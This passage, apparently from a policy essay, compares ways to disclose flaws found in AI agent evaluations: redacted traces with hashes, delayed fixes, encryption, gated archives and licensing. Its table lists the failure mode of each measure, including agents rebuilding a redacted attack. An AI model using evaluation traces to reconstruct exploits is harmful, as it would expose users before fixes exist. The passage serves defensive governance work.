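Several of these measures work better together. An evaluator could report a flaw, publish a redacted trace with the hash of the original, let vetted readers check the full version, and release that version publicly once users have installed the fix. Licensing would add a penalty for skipping those steps, but someone would still have to redact the trace and write the patch.

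| Measure | What it can prevent | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rules | Careless release by academics | Authors and reviewers | Authors write more and change little; companies publish elsewhere |
| Delay until a fix is in use | Attacks with a ready-made exploit while users are exposed | Evaluators and readers, who wait | Makers are slow, or the fix is incomplete |
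| Redaction | Release of exploits, passwords and names | Evaluators' staff; auditors, who see less | Agents rebuild the attack, or developers hide bad results |
| Encryption with a public password | Accidental use in training or search | Almost nobody | Attackers type the password |
| Encryption with a delayed key | Early reading and later tampering | Readers, who wait | The key leaks and nobody can recall the copies |
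| Gated archive with vetted readers | Casual and anonymous access | Archive operators; outsiders without credentials | Theft, a dishonest reader or biased admissions |
| Limit on bulk release | Some training on traces from unreleased models | Researchers who need large datasets | Small releases add up, or attackers generate their own |
| Government first | Early publication of flaws that no single maker can fix | The public, which must act on little information | Officials exploit the flaw, or others find it |
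| Narrow licence | Foreign transfer of the most dangerous exploits and archives | A few evaluators and a licensing office | Holders misclassify files, or new techniques escape |
| Licence for all trajectories | Lawful foreign transfer of every trace without permission | Nearly all evaluators | Harmless files overwhelm officials, and attackers make their own traces |
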